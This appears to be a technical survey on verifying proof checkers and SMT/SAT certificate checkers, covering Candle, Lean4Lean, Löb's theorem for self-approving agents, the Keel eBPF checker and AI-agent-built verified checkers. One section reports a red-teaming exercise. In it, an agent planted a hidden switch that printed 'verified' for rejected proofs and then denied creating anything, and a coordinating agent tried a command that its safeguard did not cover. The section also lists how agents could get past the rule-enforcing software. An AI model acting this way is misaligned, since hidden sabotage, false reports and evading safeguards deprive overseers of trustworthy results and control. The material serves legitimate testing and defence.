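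They therefore put the assumption about sets into their theorems instead of adding an axiom to HOL. If some universe satisfies the usual axioms about sets, other than the axiom of infinity, HOL's rules are sound. If that universe also contains an infinite set, HOL is consistent.

A universe built from the natural numbers shows that these set axioms do not contradict one another. In it, *n* is a member of *m* if the digit in position *n* of *m*'s binary form is 1, counting from zero at the right. Five is 101 in binary, so it stands for the set {0, 2}, and zero stands for the empty set. This universe satisfies every axiom in the first theorem, but it contains no infinite set because every number has only finitely many binary digits. Building a universe inside HOL that also contained an infinite set would have given HOL a proof of its own consistency.

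### A bug that proves its own absence

The practical objection to using HOL Light to verify its own kernel is that a soundness bug in the kernel could make any statement provable, including the statement that the kernel has no bugs.

Harrison first replied that a bug would be unlikely to help prove its own absence by chance. This argument is convincing for a proof that a person wrote in good faith, but much less so for one written by an AI model that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof.

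The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Steven Obua's work lets HOL Light log every step of a proof, and Isabelle/HOL can check the log. The two systems implement similar logics but have very different internal designs, so they are unlikely to share a coding error. But this check would not expose a flaw in the logic they share.

Kumar and colleagues give much the same answer about HOL4, since other systems can check its exported proofs. They write that people must still trust something, but it need not be HOL4. They also suggest having a verified prover check the proof of its own correctness. Success would increase their confidence but would not prove the prover correct, because it might have exactly the flaw that makes it accept a faulty proof.

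### Milawa, MetaCoq and Lean4Lean

Three other projects set out to prove a checker correct. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen did so for Milawa, a prover for a simple logic. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for Rocq in MetaCoq, now called MetaRocq, and Carneiro is doing the same for Lean in Lean4Lean. The projects differ in how much of the software beneath the checker their proofs cover and in what they assume about the logic.

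| Project | Where the proof is done | How far down it reaches | What it takes for granted about the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | HOL4 | machine code | a large enough universe of sets, needed for consistency |
| Milawa | HOL4 | machine code | nothing beyond HOL |
| MetaCoq | Rocq | a simple untyped language | every computation ends |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | parts of the checker's source code | properties of Lean's types that are still unproved |

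Milawa's proof reached machine code before Candle's did. Abrahamsson describes Milawa's logic as a fragment of first-order logic with recursive functions but without "for all" and "there exists". Milawa runs on Jitawa, a verified system for the programming language Lisp that is considerably simpler than the compilers behind provers like HOL Light. Because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL, Davis and Myreen could prove it sound in HOL4 without any extra assumption about sets. Many users would find that logic restrictive, though, and part of Candle's contribution was a proof that also reaches machine code for a logic people already use for mathematics.

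Rocq's logic is more complicated. To decide whether two types match, Rocq may have to evaluate both and compare the results, so a checker is only sure to finish if every such evaluation ends. This property, called *normalisation*, also implies that the logic is consistent. A proof of False that used no assumptions would evaluate to a proof in simplest form, and False has no such proof. By Gödel's theorem, then, Rocq cannot prove normalisation for its whole logic unless that logic is inconsistent. Sozeau and colleagues assume normalisation as an axiom and prove their checker correct on that basis.

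Normalisation is a reasonable assumption for the logic on paper, but people found several of the recent soundness bugs in Rocq's termination check. If that check accepts a function that runs forever, normalisation fails for what Rocq actually accepts. The verified checker also omits some of Rocq's features, including its module system. To run the checker, people must translate it into another language. Sozeau and colleagues wrote their own translator after finding faults in Rocq's. They verified its translation only as far as a simple untyped language, so the proof does not cover the OCaml code that people would run.

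Lean4Lean is already practical as a checker. Carneiro reports that it runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own C++ kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The proof that it is correct is much less complete. Carneiro has defined Lean's typing rules inside Lean and proved several basic facts about them, including that substituting an expression of the right type for a variable never produces an ill-typed result. Carneiro has also verified some representative functions from the checker. The work has already exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

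A harder problem is *unique typing*, the claim that if one expression has two types, Lean's rules make those types equal. Carneiro published a proof of it, then reported an error in that proof in the 2024 version of the Lean4Lean paper and downgraded the theorem to a conjecture. The proof assigned levels to facts about types to avoid circular reasoning. It needed the result of substituting an expression at level 2 into one at level 3 to stay at level 3, but in general the result may rise to level 5. The correctness proof for the checker needs some form of the conjecture, though the earlier consistency proof for Lean doesn't.

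According to the later version of the paper, the biggest remaining theoretical gap is that Carneiro's formal theory does not yet specify which declarations of new data types are safe, although his checker handles them. The false Collatz disproof of July 2026 exploited a bug in the same part of Lean. A partial proof can therefore leave out the riskiest code, so anyone who relies on a "verified" checker should find out which functions the proof covers.

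### Two challenges to the usual reading of Gödel

In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001), Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency, for suitable definitions of a proof. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they have less arithmetic than it requires. In particular, they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. The common summary of the theorem, "no system can prove its own consistency", is therefore too broad.

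Willard's theories are an exception, but they offer little to someone who wants to verify a prover. They cannot prove that multiplication always gives an answer, as HOL, Rocq and Lean all do, and engineers need at least that much to reason about ordinary programs. A theory's proof of its own consistency also gives no reassurance to someone who suspects the theory is inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory would also have such a proof.

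Sergei Artemov raised a different challenge in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Gödel's theorem is about a single sentence, "no proof ends in a contradiction". Artemov argues that one can also express consistency as an endless series of claims, "D does not end in a contradiction", one for each possible proof D. For Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, he describes a procedure that takes any D and produces a proof of the corresponding claim. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this procedure always works, which Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid.

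Critics can accept the mathematics and still doubt that it answers a sceptic, because a similar result is easy to get. If D is harmless, meaning that it does not end in a contradiction, this can be proved in Peano arithmetic by going through D line by line. If D does end in a contradiction, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and proves every claim, including the claim that D is harmless. Either way Peano arithmetic proves the claim, and the same reasoning works for an inconsistent theory. Artemov's procedure is more informative than this shortcut, but it still gives a proof that D is harmless, and the sceptic has to trust Peano arithmetic before concluding that D really is harmless.

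### When a verifier must approve its own successor

The step from "T proves φ" to "φ" matters most when a verifier has to approve a replacement for itself. It can make that step for every φ only if it trusts its own logic, and Löb's theorem restricts how far a theory can do that:

If T ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. This follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves this implication. Adding "not φ" to T as an axiom gives a larger theory, which proves that T has no proof of φ. But T has no proof of φ exactly when adding "not φ" causes no contradiction, so the larger theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

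Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagine an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe, and that wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent doesn't know in advance which actions the successor will take, so it would like to reason that they will all be safe because the successor acts only on a proof of safety. To do this, it has to prove "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that only for actions it can already prove safe, so it cannot leave the choice of actions to its successor.

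A parent system can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker logic, whose soundness the parent can prove. The successor then has to give its own successor a still weaker logic, and the series can run out, which would make this a poor basis for a system meant to improve itself indefinitely.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar developed a *reflection principle* in HOL4. They distinguish an inner HOL, which they describe as a mathematical object, from the outer HOL in which they reason about it. The principle lets them conclude φ in the outer system from a proof of φ in the inner one. By the soundness theorem from Kumar's earlier work, anything the inner system proves is true in every model. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model that mirrors the outer system's types and constants, and a program that proves, formula by formula, that truth in the model matches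 truth outside it. So if the inner system proves φ, then φ is true in the model and therefore true outside it.

This requires assuming that the outer HOL has a type whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. A size is strongly inaccessible if it is uncountable, the set of all subsets of any smaller set is also smaller, and combining fewer than that many smaller sets never reaches it. The assumption is much stronger than Harrison's axiom I, and Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that it is stronger than a model of HOL needs.

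It also doesn't escape Löb's theorem, because the outer system assumes something that proofs in the inner system cannot use. If the inner proofs can assume one inaccessible cardinal, the outer system needs two. Let L(*n*) be the assumption that there are *n* inaccessible cardinals. In general, if the inner system proves that L(*n*) implies φ, then the outer system can conclude that L(*n* + 1) implies φ.

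That alone looks like the weakening series again. Fallenstein and Kumar avoid it by counting updates as well as cardinals. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(*n*, v) mean that version v and every later version it permits behave safely for *n* updates. The current version installs v only if it receives a proof that, for every *n*, L(*n*) implies Safe(*n*, v).

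To show that the first version is safe for *n* + 1 updates, assume L(*n* + 1). Any replacement v has come with the required proof, so the reflection principle gives Safe(*n*, v). If the first version also behaves safely until it is replaced, it is safe for *n* + 1 updates. Reflection uses up one cardinal, but the update also reduces the number of remaining updates by one. The result for the first version therefore has exactly the form that it requires of its successors, and a successor can use the same argument to approve the next version without weakening the rule.

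The argument needs L(*n*) for every *n*. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in set theory if one assumes a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity. They had not yet applied the method to a working self-modifying system. The main practical difficulty there would probably be proving ordinary safety properties of a large program, rather than justifying assumptions about inaccessible cardinals.

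Milawa already uses a simpler solution. It lets a user replace its entire proof checker after proving that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one accepts. Löb's theorem is no obstacle because this proof only compares what the two checkers can prove and doesn't need to establish that their theorems are true. Milawa can therefore move from a slow, basic checker to one that takes much larger steps, but the new checker can never prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Such a system could adopt a stronger logic, but its users would have to accept the stronger assumptions about sets that the proof requires.

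## Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

Unlike proof assistants, Dafny, F\* and Verus, three verifiers for ordinary programs, usually accept a program without producing a proof to check. The programmer annotates the code with conditions, such as what a function requires and what it guarantees about its result. For each guarantee, the verifier writes a formula describing how it could fail and passes the formula to an *SMT solver*, a program that extends SAT solving to numbers, functions and other kinds of data. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the guarantee cannot fail, and the verifier accepts it. Verus relies on Z3, a solver that Leonardo de Moura co-created before Lean.

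TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* gives a small example from the verification of cryptographic programs. A variable b should be 0 or 1, and the compiled program enforces this with the equation b(b − 1) = 0. The verifier queries the solver for a value of b that satisfies the equation but is neither 0 nor 1. There is none, so the answer is "unsatisfiable".

Solvers spare people most of the work of writing proofs, but Donaldson (2026) describes them as brittle. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can cause a working proof to fail or time out. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that the problem got worse as their code grew, until it delayed deployments.

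Users can see these failures, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" gives no warning. TBTL was testing its own verifier when cvc5, another leading solver, reported that the equation 2x + y = 4 was unsatisfiable, although x = 0 and y = 4 is a solution. The solver had treated 2x + y as a two-digit binary number, which can't exceed 3. That reasoning is valid if x and y are each 0 or 1, but the code drew its conclusion a few lines before it checked whether they were. cvc5 adopted a fix that moved six lines in February 2026. Until then, any verifier that used this part of cvc5 could have approved a flawed program.

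According to Philipp, Z3 alone has had dozens of soundness bugs. Proving Z3 correct would be an enormous job, and every change its developers made would undo part of the work. It is easier to have the solver produce a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer and to prove only the certificate checker correct, which removes the solver from the trusted base.

### Certificates for SAT and SMT

Good verified checkers already exist for SAT. Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen wrote the LRAT checker cake_lpr in CakeML, the language Candle runs on, so its correctness proof also covers the machine code. Mathematicians can use such checkers too, as Harder did for the lower bound on sorting networks.

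A verified checker can be fast. Philipp's LRAT checker, written in Rust and verified with Verus, was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on 29 proofs. On a single thread it was about as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker, and with eight threads it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. These timings are rough because they come from one busy laptop. However, the checker depends on the ordinary Rust compiler, which has no correctness proof.

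The extra threads help because the checker can test many steps separately. One thread can test step 6, assuming clause 5 is correct, while another tests step 5. If every step passes, clause 5 follows from the original clauses, clause 6 follows from those and clause 5, and so on down to the empty clause.

SMT certificates need more kinds of step. Suppose a query requires 2x + 3y ≥ 13, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2. The certificate can supply the multipliers 1, 2 and 3 for these conditions. The checker doubles the second condition, triples the third and adds the results to get 2x + 3y ≤ 10, which contradicts the first. The solver may have to search for the multipliers, but the checker only has to do arithmetic. Other steps replace a term with an equal one, or apply a general statement to a particular value.

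LRAT also allows steps that add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, provided that adding it cannot make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable. These steps are safe for SAT but not for SMT. If the only clause is q, for example, a SAT proof can safely add the clause p, because nothing else mentions p. In SMT, however, p might stand for "x > 0" and q for "x < 0". The two clauses then contradict each other, although any negative x satisfies q alone. Philipp's SMT format therefore excludes such steps.

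### Thirteen bugs in a checker for the Linux kernel

Each additional kind of step a checker handles is another place where it can go wrong. Such errors are especially dangerous in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where one unsafe memory access can compromise the whole machine. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel after a verifier has checked them. This verifier tracks the range of each value separately, so it loses information about how the values are related.

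*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes n bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then up to 800 − n more from position n, so it never goes past byte 800. The verifier computes a range of 0 to 800 for both n and 800 − n. It then adds the two ranges and calculates that the second write could reach byte 1,600.

In the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Hao Sun and Zhendong Su proposed in 2025, the verifier sends a condition it can't establish to cvc5, a solver that runs outside the Linux kernel and returns a certificate. A checker inside the kernel then accepts or rejects the certificate. The certificate for the example has 33 steps, and the crucial one states that n + (800 − n) = 800. An attacker can submit any certificate, so the security of the arrangement depends on the checker, which is about 5,500 lines of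 unverified C.

In November 2026, Cai and colleagues reported 13 bugs in that checker that they had found while building a verified replacement called Keel. In the simplest, the checker accepted two kinds of step without checking them. One kind justifies equations such as n + (800 − n) = 800, so the checker would also have accepted a step claiming that y + 1 = y. These two kinds made up 7.2% of the steps in the programs that Sun and Su had used to evaluate BCF.

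Six more bugs were in rules that could produce false conclusions. Under one of these rules, y·a < x·a holds exactly when y and x differ, a is not zero, and "y < x" and "a > 0" are either both true or both false. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but it can fail for numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. A signed 8-bit number can only run from −128 to 127, so if y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 · 2 wraps around to −128. Then y·a < x·a is true, because −128 < 0, but the rule makes it false, because 64 < 0 is false while 2 > 0 is true. Using this error alone, the team built a 13-step certificate that "refutes" any condition, even one that always holds.

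Four of the bugs were missing checks on what a certificate may contain, and the other two were memory errors. In one of these, a search used an array with room for 64 entries but checked its position against a limit of 128, so a deeply nested formula made it write past the end of the array. A compiler safeguard would normally halt the machine at that point. Without it, the program would have jumped to an address the attacker had chosen.

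On a version of Linux with BCF installed, the checker accepted forged certificates for two programs. Both programs were safe, and cvc5 had produced genuine certificates for them, but the same kind of forgery would work for an unsafe program.

Failed proofs revealed only two of the 13 bugs. AI tools found most of the others by comparing BCF's code with the specification for Keel. The team also ran both checkers on about 64 million randomly altered certificates, which exposed two bugs that neither the proofs nor the comparison had caught. Writing a precise specification for a checker may therefore expose more bugs than proving that the checker meets it.

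### How Keel works

The proof for Keel has three parts, covering its logic, its C code and its use of time and memory.

For the logic, Cai and colleagues wrote an idealised checker in Lean. They proved that every conclusion it accepts follows from the condition that the certificate is meant to refute, so if the last conclusion is False, the condition can never hold. The checker keeps its 164 rewriting rules in a table, with a separate proof for each, so people can add a rule without changing the rest. The proof of the rule about products succeeded once the team required enough bits to hold the exact result.

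The Linux kernel can't run Lean programs, so the team wrote the working checker in EmbC, a small subset of C they had defined inside Lean. They proved that it accepts a certificate only if the idealised checker would. They also proved that it frees all the memory it allocates and never performs an operation that C leaves undefined. These results hold for every response Linux might give, including a failed request for more memory.

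An attacker might also send a short certificate that takes hours to check. To guard against this, Keel starts with time and memory budgets proportional to the size of its input. It subtracts from them before any loop or memory request whose size depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if a budget runs out. The proof therefore only has to show that each of these operations uses up some of the budget, not that Keel's data structures are efficient.

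Connecting the C code to the idealised checker took over 52,000 lines of proof for a program of about 6,600 lines.

Keel is faster than BCF's checker, even though it checks the steps that BCF's checker skips. In the Linux kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of certificates. This is partly because Keel stores each formula only once, so it can test whether two formulas are the same by comparing two numbers. Users would barely notice the difference, because checking takes up at most about 1% of a program's loading time. It probably matters more to them that Keel loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 program files as BCF's checker.

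Keel's guarantee still depends on the part of the Linux verifier that writes the condition, the definitions of bit arithmetic and of EmbC, and the assumptions about how Linux responds to requests. It also depends on a 268-line program that prints EmbC as C, and on the C compiler. The team tested the printing program and the compiler by comparing the compiled program with EmbC's definition on 1,891 certificates and on thousands of runs with simulated memory failures, and found no differences. The guarantee also depends on Lean's kernel, which Cai and colleagues leave off their list. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, and the team relies on Lean to catch the tools' mistakes.

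### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp gave AI a larger role. Agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and line of code. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

The agents built checkers for SAT, SMT and *answer-set programming*, a kind of logic programming whose solvers can report that a set of rules has no solution or that a solution is the best possible. For each certificate format, agents first wrote an Isabelle theory that defines the checker and proves it sound. Isabelle then generated the first checker program from that definition. Other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions.

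The exception is the format for fixed-width binary numbers and floating-point numbers, which has only an Isabelle checker. That checker translates each query into SAT and gets an LRAT certificate from an ordinary SAT solver.

Verus verified the Rust checkers, but it relied on Z3, the solver they are supposed to check. To address this, Philipp collected every query that Verus had sent to Z3 while verifying them, had an extended version of Z3 write certificates for its answers, and ran the checkers on those certificates. This would be circular if the Rust checkers were the only ones, but the Isabelle checkers, which depend on neither Verus nor Z3, also had to accept every certificate, so trust ultimately rests on Isabelle's kernel.

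In the test, the system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and the checker for binary and floating-point numbers accepted the other 16. Of the 3,726 queries, 3,533 came from the three Rust checkers themselves. Certification took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages. In a separate test, both answer-set checkers accepted 15,662 proofs, while 31 runs of the solver produced no valid proof.

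### The link that stays open

Even a correct "unsatisfiable" answer doesn't verify a program if the query fails to express what the programmer promised. Verus translates a Rust program into a simpler language called AIR, then translates the AIR program into queries for the solver Z3. To check the second translation, agents used Isabelle to define what an AIR program means. From that definition they generated a validator that recomputes each query and compares it with the one Verus sent. All 3,726 queries passed.

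The translation from Rust to AIR has no such check. Philipp knows of three bugs in this part of the system's Verus version, and each lets an ordinary program pass with a false guarantee. Z3 and the certificate checkers work correctly in these cases, because the query they receive is unsatisfiable. The bugs don't undermine the checkers' own verdicts, because the Isabelle checkers never run Verus. But someone who uses Verus on another program has no second check that avoids its front end.

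Ling, Dardinier and colleagues (2026), in *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)*, give an example of how such a translation can go wrong. Some verifiers track permission to read a memory location in tiny units, which a program can hand out without limit. The language they translate into may instead use fractions that add up to at most 1. Suppose the translation turns one unit into one half. Three references that each carry one unit can point to the same location in the original program, but not after translation, because three halves are more than 1. The verifier then treats this case as impossible and accepts any claim about it, even a false one. Ling and colleagues traced previously reported bugs in the verifiers Prusti, Nagini and VerCors to violations of their conditions for a sound translation.

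Researchers have proved several translations sound on paper or in a proof assistant, but Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) point out in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* that those proofs did not cover the software that performs the translation. They consider it more practical to check each run, as Philipp's validator does for AIR. They also tested Boogie, the verification layer beneath Dafny, on three million random programs, and about 2% exposed cases where Boogie wrongly rejected a program.

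### What the agents' own tests missed

Separate agents reviewed the definition of AIR six times, and it failed four times. The validator had reported full success before every review. In the fourth review, an agent found that a specially chosen name let a false proof pass both the validator and the SMT checker, because the two programs split the name into symbols differently. After the repair, they agreed on two million random or altered inputs.

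Another error was that verification did not cover which message the user saw. Philipp's checker ended by calling one of two functions, one that printed acceptance and one that printed rejection. When the agents swapped the calls as a test, the altered checker still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The agents fixed this by requiring a proof of the claim before the program could call the accepting function.

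However, no proof covered what happened inside that function. Philipp had instructed some agents to try to deceive the system, and one added a hidden setting that, when turned on, made the checker again print "verified" for a proof it had rejected. The numerical code the checker returned to other programs still signalled rejection. In its final report, the agent wrote that it had created nothing.

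The models' safety guardrails blocked or halted most of this work, so Philipp switched to a fixed list of attacks that the coordinating agent had written.

| Attack | Attempts | Successes before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| False SAT certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Error in the translation from AIR | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
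| False printed verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. Apart from the printed verdict, the successful attacks exploited the ordinary software that enforced the agents' rules. This software stopped agents from changing a specification with the editing tools, but not from the command line. It missed a forbidden instruction in an unusual type of file and another split over two lines, and it could not recognise an empty test. The validator for AIR had withstood every attack, but no rule required the agents to run it, and they had never run it on the SMT checker. Philipp counts six gaps, including the printed verdict.

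None of the listed attacks worked after the repairs, but the agents had designed the repairs for those attacks, so this is weak evidence that new ones would fail. The safeguards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could use a Python script to change both a protected file and the record meant to reveal the change. The coordinating agent has already tried to get around a safeguard, though not maliciously. When it was blocked from deleting a leftover branch of the code, it tried a lower-level command that the safeguard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

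### Bugs in established tools

Philipp also compared existing tools with the new checkers. This comparison and other tests exposed soundness bugs in three proof checkers and five solvers, including a solver that returned a valid proof of a different problem. One of the checkers was lrat-check, whose bug was described earlier. Another was drat-trim, which treated a number with a leading zero as base 8 and so read −010 as −8. It therefore found a false contradiction between the clauses "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false" when the 10 was written as 010.

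In its default configuration, Z3 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" for a problem about sets. The problem was to find a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and whose union with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution.

The answer-set solver clasp reported that a two-rule program had no solutions when it had two. For another program, it reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Few users would run into this by accident, because the program that normally prepares clasp's input avoids the faulty pattern.

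Philipp reported the bugs in drat-trim, Z3 and clasp on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both reported bugs and Z3's maintainers had fixed two of three. Philipp had not yet received a reply about drat-trim. None of the solver bugs could have affected the 3,726 certified queries, because those queries do not use the faulty features.

### What a user still has to trust

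Philipp's system takes Z3 out of the trusted base for the packages it tested, but it also adds new components.

| Component | Verus alone | With Philipp's checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | trusted | no longer trusted |
| Translation from AIR to queries | trusted | no longer trusted |
| Translation from Rust to AIR | trusted | trusted |
| Verus's standard library and the Rust compiler | trusted | trusted |
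| Specifications | trusted | trusted |
| Isabelle's kernel and code generator | not involved | trusted |
| Code that reads certificates' input files and prints verdicts | not involved | trusted |
| Software that polices the agents | not involved | trusted |

For answer-set programming, users no longer have to trust clasp, but they do have to trust the program that prepares its input.

The specifications and their copies in Verus come to about 5,000 lines, so a human has far less to read than the more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. However, nobody read another roughly 8,500 lines of trusted code, most of which parses input files. A reviewer planted 18 errors in the part that reads binary and floating-point queries, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of them. Three of the missed errors could have led to false verdicts, for example by confusing "greater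 than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

The perfect score on 3,726 queries is also weak evidence about Verus programs in general. Of the 20 packages, three were the checkers, nine came from an earlier tutorial by Philipp, and eight were written by an agent to explore Verus's features. The agents designed the SMT format around what these packages needed, and the system does not certify queries about text strings, for instance. Philipp also has not tried it on the security analyses that motivated the work.

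All the agents used models from one family, and almost all used the same model, so the reviewing agents could make the same mistakes even though they could not see one another's output. Shared mistakes are less of a danger for the proofs, because Isabelle and Verus check them in different ways. Specifications, file readers and reviews have no comparable protection. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair.

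## Running several independent checkers

A user can also give the same proof to several checkers and accept it only if all of them do. Nobody has to prove any of the checkers correct, and a false proof gets through only if every checker wrongly accepts it. Engineers call the general method *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification and the system compares their outputs.

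Proof checking suits this method unusually well because the user can wait when checkers disagree. Flight computers must issue some command even when they disagree, so designers often let the majority decide. If three proof checkers accept a proof and a fourth rejects it, the user can withhold the theorem until somebody finds out why. This takes time, but one sound checker is enough to keep a false theorem out, as long as all four check the same theorem.

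### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean probably has more checkers than any other proof assistant. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs them all on the same set of exported proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers in 14 programming languages, including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX, a typesetting language. The test suite had 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

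Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs. They include Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main outside checker. A few of these scores overstate how well the checker did. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site can't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so it counts both as rejections.

Extra checks take little processor time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, Nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds.

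A second kernel can catch bugs such as the cache bug that OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes how the bug made the kernel generate an induction rule without the induction hypothesis. One part of the rule expected four arguments but received three, so the next argument took the missing one's place.

Running the official kernel again did not help, because it generated the same faulty rule when it replayed the exported proof. Nanoda and other kernels that construct the rule in their own way rejected the proof. The attack also needed certain *hashes* to match, which are short numbers that a program computes from expressions to compare them quickly. The match depended on the names the official kernel gives its temporary variables, so a kernel that worked differently was unlikely to fail in the same way. But two other checkers, rpylean and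 nyaya, also accepted the proof.

The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, now treats outside checkers as part of the defence against false proofs. Its manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, warns that some kernel bugs can get a false proof past Comparator unless the user also runs a checker such as nanoda. In a roadmap, the organisation plans a command that rechecks a project with every kernel shipped with Lean, including newly developed ones, and it wants every user to run such checks routinely.

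Comparing checkers also improves them before anyone attacks them. In January 2026, according to the Zulip Chat Archive, nanoda's author Chris Bailey added a check that a theorem's statement is a proposition and worked on a stricter rule against duplicate names. When the site scored an offshoot of nanoda in an earlier round, the site had only 49 invalid proofs, about half as many as in November.

Requiring every checker to accept a proof also means rejecting more valid proofs. Lean4Lean, the checker that Carneiro is trying to prove correct, accepts none of the 97 invalid proofs but wrongly rejects seven of the valid ones. One of those seven is a 1.5-gigabyte file, so it may have taken a great deal of work to produce, and a panel that included Lean4Lean would reject it.

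### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose two checkers each fail on one input in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. This calculation holds only if one checker's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why this is usually false, even for programmers who never communicate. Imagine picking a program at random from all the programs that people might write for a given specification. For each input, let θ be the chance that this program fails on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and a tricky one has a higher θ. Two separately chosen programs both fail on the input with chance θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

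P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E means the average over inputs. The term (E[θ])² would be the probability of joint failure if failures were independent, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

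For example, suppose θ is 0.1 for 1% of inputs and zero for the rest. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in a thousand. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. In fact, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times more often. If one version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the other version fails on those 10% of the time. Adding a third version makes joint failures ten times rarer, instead of the thousand times rarer expected under independence.

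In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be negative, and then the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts. If method B in the example also has trouble with 1% of inputs, but none of the same ones as method A, the two versions never fail together. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the versions fail together once in 20,000.

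This suggests looking for checkers that work differently rather than rewriting one algorithm in another language. For Lean, Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models is one candidate. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a wager between two writers who go by Max and Thomas, describes it as a step towards translating Lean's data types into simpler forms that a verified kernel for a simpler logic could check. Kernels designed like the official one have repeatedly had trouble with nested data types, where a type appears inside another type in its own definition. A checker that first translated these into simpler forms would face different difficulties, although its translation could have bugs too. An Arena entry named ind-models, apparently a version of Breitner's program, is correct on all 247 tests that have a fixed answer.

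### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

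Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced the failures to individual mistakes. Some versions contained much the same mistake. Others contained unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs involved awkward special cases in the geometry. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this, since it requires only that some inputs be harder than others.

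The experiment started a long argument. Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues objected that Knight and Leveson had not followed the careful development process the method requires. Critics also objected to the use of students. Knight and Leveson answered that they had set out to test one assumption, not to show that N-version programming is useless.

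Their data supports that narrower claim. On average, three versions deciding by majority vote failed about 19 times less often than a single version. That is a substantial gain, but an engineer who had relied on the multiplied probabilities would still have badly underestimated the remaining risk. Better programmers and a stricter process would presumably lower θ, but would make failures independent only if all inputs became equally easy.

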